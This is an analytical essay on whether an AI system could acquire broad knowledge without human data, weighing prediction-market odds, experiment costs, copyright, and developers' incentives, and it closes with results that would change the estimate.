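
Using many robots at once would greatly shorten the time needed for physical practice. If each attempt at a physical task takes ten seconds, one robot would need about nine years to make 29 million attempts, the number of games AlphaGo Zero played. A thousand robots could do it in about three and a half days, not counting repairs, but people would have to pay for the robots and supply objects for them to handle.

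### How much time could better methods save?

Running experiments in parallel saves the most time when none depends on another's result. Suppose, for illustration, that rediscovering medicine takes 10,000 studies of two years each. One laboratory doing them in turn would need 20,000 years, while 10,000 laboratories could finish in two years if every study could start at once. But some studies need the results of earlier ones. Researchers can't test penicillin, for example, until someone has discovered it. If the longest sequence in which each study depends on the one before contains 30 studies, the work will take at least 60 years, however many laboratories take part.

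A machine with enough money could save time by starting follow-up studies before the earlier results came in. If a study had two possible results, the machine could start a follow-up for each and discard the one it didn't need. Doing this for ten studies in a row would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of the final follow-up, so the method quickly becomes too expensive. It also works only when the machine can list the possible results in advance, which it often can't do for important discoveries.

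Some slow processes have left records that a machine could read without human help. It could learn how oaks grow over two centuries by comparing trees of different ages, or study past climates from Antarctic ice that is up to 800,000 years old. No such record exists for a new drug or artificial hip. Hospital records could show how older ones performed, but those records are human input.

Simulation could replace some of the studies in the chain. If it reliably replaced 20 of the 30 in the example, the minimum would fall from 60 years to 20. DeepMind's AlphaFold has done something similar for proteins. It has predicted the structures of about 200 million of them, while measuring a single one can take a laboratory months or years. But AlphaFold was trained on roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century, and a blank machine would have to make many such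 measurements itself before it could build an equivalent.

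## How likely is it, and who would have a reason to do it?

Hardly anyone has estimated how likely this is. The closest estimate comes from *GPT-Zero*, a Manifold market on whether anyone will reveal, by 2030, an AI that acquired knowledge like GPT-4's without mimicking humans. In July 2025 the market price implied a 33 per cent chance, which is probably much too high.

### What is the market price worth?

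In the autumn of 2024, the Manifold market *GPT-Zero* had 18 traders and a price of 16 per cent. By July 2025 it had 22 traders and the price had doubled, although people had traded only about 250 more mana, the site's play money.

Prices jump like this because Manifold's software takes the other side of most trades and sets the price by a formula. In a simple version, the software holds *y* YES shares and *n* NO shares, the price of YES is *n*/(*y* + *n*), and every trade keeps *y* × *n* constant. Suppose it holds 100 of each, so the price is 50 per cent, and someone spends 100 mana on YES. The software turns the mana into 100 more shares of each kind, then gives the buyer YES shares until the product is 10,000 again. That leaves 200 NO shares and 50 YES shares, so the price is 200/250, or 80 per cent. With 1,000 of each to start, the same purchase would have moved the price only to 55 per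 cent. In another thin market, Manifold's *Are LLMs capable of reaching AGI?*, one purchase of 500 mana moved the price from 40 to 65 per cent.

Other traders can correct a bad price, but they have little reason to when the answer is years away. In July 2025, a trader who thought the true chance was 10 per cent could buy a NO share for 0.67 mana that would pay 1 if nobody succeeded, for an expected gain of about 34 per cent. Over four and a half years, that is only 7 per cent a year, and the trader could use the same mana on questions that settle next month. A member of Manifold's team acknowledged this problem in a comment on Astral Codex Ten.

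A YES on *GPT-Zero* is also harder to reach than the written criteria suggest. In the comments, its author ruled out a system that gathers its knowledge by searching the internet, and a model that learns from text written by another model trained on the internet.

A YES requires somebody to make a serious attempt without human text, find a method that works in many subjects, use it to reach roughly GPT-4's range, and reveal the result before 2030. The overall chance is 33 per cent only if these four steps average about 76 per cent each, given the ones before. The first is likely, because Ineffable Intelligence has the money and says it will try. The second and third are much harder. FutureSearch's median forecast puts even Ineffable's first public result in 2028, and getting from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, to GPT-4 took almost six years. If the four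 chances are 90, 20, 30 and 90 per cent, the total is about 5 per cent. Those figures are guesses, and the 20 looks high. The main reason not to go lower is that AI systems are speeding up AI research.

Similar questions on Manifold don't help much. *Will any widely used LLM be pre-trained with abstract synthetic data* stood at 72 per cent, with only four traders. The data must come from an algorithm that fits in 100 megabytes, such as one that writes random programs and runs them. A model that trained on such data for a day and on web pages for three months would apparently count. Traders on *Will tweaking current Large Language Models* gave a 19 per cent chance in May 2026 that such tweaks will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a person across the board. But the answer would be NO if a new kind of network reached AGI first by training on the same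 web pages, so the low probability isn't evidence about whether AI could learn without people.

### Why forecasts of general AI don't answer the question

Far more people forecast AGI. On Metaculus, where users submit probabilities instead of placing bets, about 1,900 people have forecast when the first general AI system will appear. In October 2026 their median was November 2030, and the middle half of the distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. In June the median had been February 2033.

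Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria. A single system must do four things:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask it
- assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from human-readable instructions
- average at least 90 per cent on a large set of questions in many academic subjects, with no subject below 75
- solve 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

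None of the criteria concerns training data, and training on human writing is an obvious way to prepare a system for most of them. A machine that had worked out chemistry for itself but had never been exposed to human language would quickly fail the Turing test. Either forecast could therefore come true without the other.

An older Metaculus question, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), sounds even closer to epistemic parity. It proposes an exam in which a machine competes with three graduate students, and by November 2025 forecasters gave a machine a 96 per cent chance of passing by the deadline. But Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030*, which uses the same test with an earlier deadline, gives both sides full internet access during the exam, so the machine can look up human knowledge as it works.

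The systems now closest to meeting these criteria all learned from human text. If they meet them around 2030, AI will have reached human level while still depending on human input, and developers will have one less reason to remove that dependence. But a system that can do AI research could also make experiments with blank learners much cheaper, so early success with human text might speed up success without it.

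### Why pay more for less?

A rough calculation shows that reusing human knowledge is much cheaper than rediscovering it. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a 20-token sentence that gives a compound's melting point takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 20, or about 1.2 × 10¹³, FLOP per pass. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, a thousand passes use 12,000 joules, which costs about a thirtieth of a cent at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if chips and buildings make the real cost ten times higher, it is only a third of a cent. Measuring the melting point takes a sample, an instrument and a person or machine to operate it, so it will cost at least a few dollars. The cost gap is far larger for knowledge such as how an artificial hip performs over 15 years.

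Even if an AI system could learn from scratch, developers would still have a reason to give it human text. A developer whose machine could rediscover chemistry could save a lot of work by giving it a chemistry textbook, and a competitor surely would. A company that wants the most capable system has reason to withhold text only if the text does harm or costs more than it is worth.

### Reasons to do without human data

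Developers most often mention a shortage of text, but that is a weak reason for starting blank. In September 2025 Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use a thousand times as much computation as the largest models at the time. If the efficient amount of data grows with the square root of computation, they would need about 32 times as much data. Starting from a training set the size of DeepSeek-V4's, that is roughly 1,000 trillion tokens, over three times Epoch's central estimate of the usable stock. Epoch still thought that synthetic data, images, sound and video could fill the gap. In any case, a developer running out of text needs other data, which it can add without discarding the text it has.

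Copyright could make text expensive, but developers would turn to older books and licensed collections before they stopped using text altogether. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, about $3,000 a book. If a book has 125,000 tokens, that is 2.4 cents a token, and at that rate DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens would cost almost $800 billion. Nobody is likely to pay anything like that, because the settlement concerned piracy, and an ordinary copy of a book costs a few dollars. Developers evidently still consider the copyright risk acceptable. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes Thinking Machines Lab's admission that its training data includes material that "may be subject to intellectual property protection".

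The claim that imitation limits a machine is more important, because it implies that training on human data can make a system worse. Sutton argued in June 2026 that generative AI imitates well but can't evaluate its own output, and so can't make real discoveries, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. This is a fair criticism of pretraining alone. But developers already add evaluation with proof checkers, program tests and laboratory measurements, and OpenAI's recent mathematical results came from a model that was presumably trained on human text first.

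Predictions about what text can never teach also have a poor record. In 2022, according to 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, LeCun said no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within months, GPT-3.5 could answer the question fairly consistently. Go is still the best evidence that human examples can limit a program, but the match between AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master didn't isolate the effect of those examples.

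The better reason to try is scientific. When a language model proposes a good hypothesis, it is hard to rule out that it had read something similar. A machine that reached the same idea without any human knowledge would remove that doubt, and would also show which parts of human knowledge any capable learner tends to reach. Small experiments of this kind are cheap. At 10¹² FLOP per joule, training the largest learner in Cowsik and colleagues' experiment would have used about 1.4 kilowatt-hours, enough to run an oven for about an hour. This excludes the generator and all the preliminary trials. University groups can therefore afford to keep trying, whether or not the work is commercially worthwhile.

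A new company may also have a business reason to try a different approach. Kahn lists Ineffable among the "neolabs", young companies that hope to build superintelligence, along with Thinking Machines Lab, Safe Superintelligence, Sakana AI and several others. A newcomer that trains an ordinary language model has to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at what they do best. Thinking Machines released a model called Inkling and admitted it was not at the frontier.

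Investors can have reason to fund AI that learns without human input even if they don't expect it to work. Kahn reports that Ineffable was valued at $5 billion in April 2026. If success made the company worth $1 trillion, a one in 200 chance would justify that price, ignoring the wait and the further money it will need. The valuation is therefore poor evidence that success is likely.

### Start with people, continue alone

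Most developers have compromised by training a system on human data first and then having it improve through practice. DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero, and Physical Intelligence does it with robots. This makes sense because human data is most valuable at the beginning, when an untrained system would hardly ever earn a reward. Once a system succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts, each further human example adds less.

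The large laboratories follow the same route with language models. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments, where models learn to use a web browser or write financial models in Excel. He finds this hard to reconcile with the belief that human-like learners are close, because models that will soon learn on the job don't need to be taught Excel in advance. This is a good objection to spending heavily on practice environments, but it doesn't apply to pretraining, since even a new employee who learns quickly on the job benefits from being able to read.

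The compromise may not suit every future method. Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from something more like a brain than a language model. A commenter on his *Foom & Doom 1* objected that practically any approach can mix imitation with reinforcement learning, so developers could make a brain-like system imitate more than people do. But imitation can get in the way of understanding. Someone who automatically repeated whatever they heard, without asking whether it made sense, might understand less. Whether this would happen to a machine depends on how it imitates. A machine could also read a book without copying it, as people do.

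If the mixed route keeps working, a YES on *GPT-Zero* becomes less likely. The route could also lead to systems that rely less and less on human input, but a system that used human text only for its first week would still have gotten some of its knowledge from people.

### What do the main parties expect?

Silver has made the boldest statement. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reported in January 2026 that he wanted to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". That April, Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária* ("Who is David Silver, the scientist behind a new billion-dollar bet") quoted his later remark to WIRED that human data is like a fossil fuel that provided an incredible shortcut, while systems that teach themselves are like a renewable source. His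 critics could also use the comparison, since people keep burning cheap fuel long after an alternative exists, and text, unlike coal, can be reused.

Sutton is less dismissive of language models than his criticism suggests. In a 2026 podcast for Sequoia Capital, he estimated that they amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. Oak Lab's long-term goal is to build a trillion-parameter mind that runs on 20 watts.

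In late 2025 Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of OpenAI and later Safe Superintelligence, expected an AI that can learn as well as a person within 5 to 20 years, according to The Information. That is close to the ability standard of parity, though such an AI could still rely on teachers, as people do.

The Decoder reported in January 2026 that many researchers at the largest laboratories still think language models can advance much further. Byrnes guessed in *Foom & Doom 1* that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance see these models as on a continuous path to superintelligence. Neither claim includes a date by which a machine that starts without human knowledge would match GPT-4's range.

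### Results that would change the odds

Repeating the zero-data experiment with a thousand times as much computation, about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the learner, would be informative. A single B200 chip running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could do that in under 2,000 hours. If the published trend holds, the part of the error on English that computation can remove would shrink to 43 per cent of its present size. The model's score, now about 5 bits per byte, would fall to 4.4 if the floor (the error that more computation cannot remove) is 4, and to 3.3 if the floor is 2. A score above 4.4 should lower the odds that an AI system could reach human-level knowledge without human input, while a score below 3, about as good as gzip, should raise them, because it would mean that the floor is under 1.5 or that the trend has steepened.

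A system like Minimo could start from axioms and random parameters, propose on its own that there are infinitely many primes, and prove it in a form that software can check. That would be a large advance on statements about multiplying the identity element by itself. If much larger training runs still produced only longer versions of those statements, it would suggest that systems starting this way can't identify which statements are worth proving.

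Ineffable's first technical paper should show whether any part of its system, including the reward, began with human text or recordings. If any part did, the company would have returned to human data, as Dreamer 4 did, and the odds of reaching human-level knowledge without human input should fall. The odds should rise if an agent that started without either predicts the results of new physical measurements better than a language model trained with the same amount of computation.

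The economic argument would be much weaker if human data made a system worse outside games. To test this, researchers could train two robots for the same number of hours, one from scratch and one from human demonstrations followed by practice, and compare how often they complete unfamiliar tasks. If the robot trained from scratch consistently did better, companies would have a reason to leave human data out even when it is free.

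Spending on human experts, roughly estimated at over $10 billion a year, is another indicator. It should fall if machines can find their own problems and check their own answers. If it halves while models keep improving, developers will have found a substitute for some human input, though not necessarily for human-written text.

If no blank machine has done anything useful outside a simulator by January 2029, developers will have one year left to reach GPT-4's range, and a probability above 1 or 2 per cent on the 2030 question would be hard to defend.
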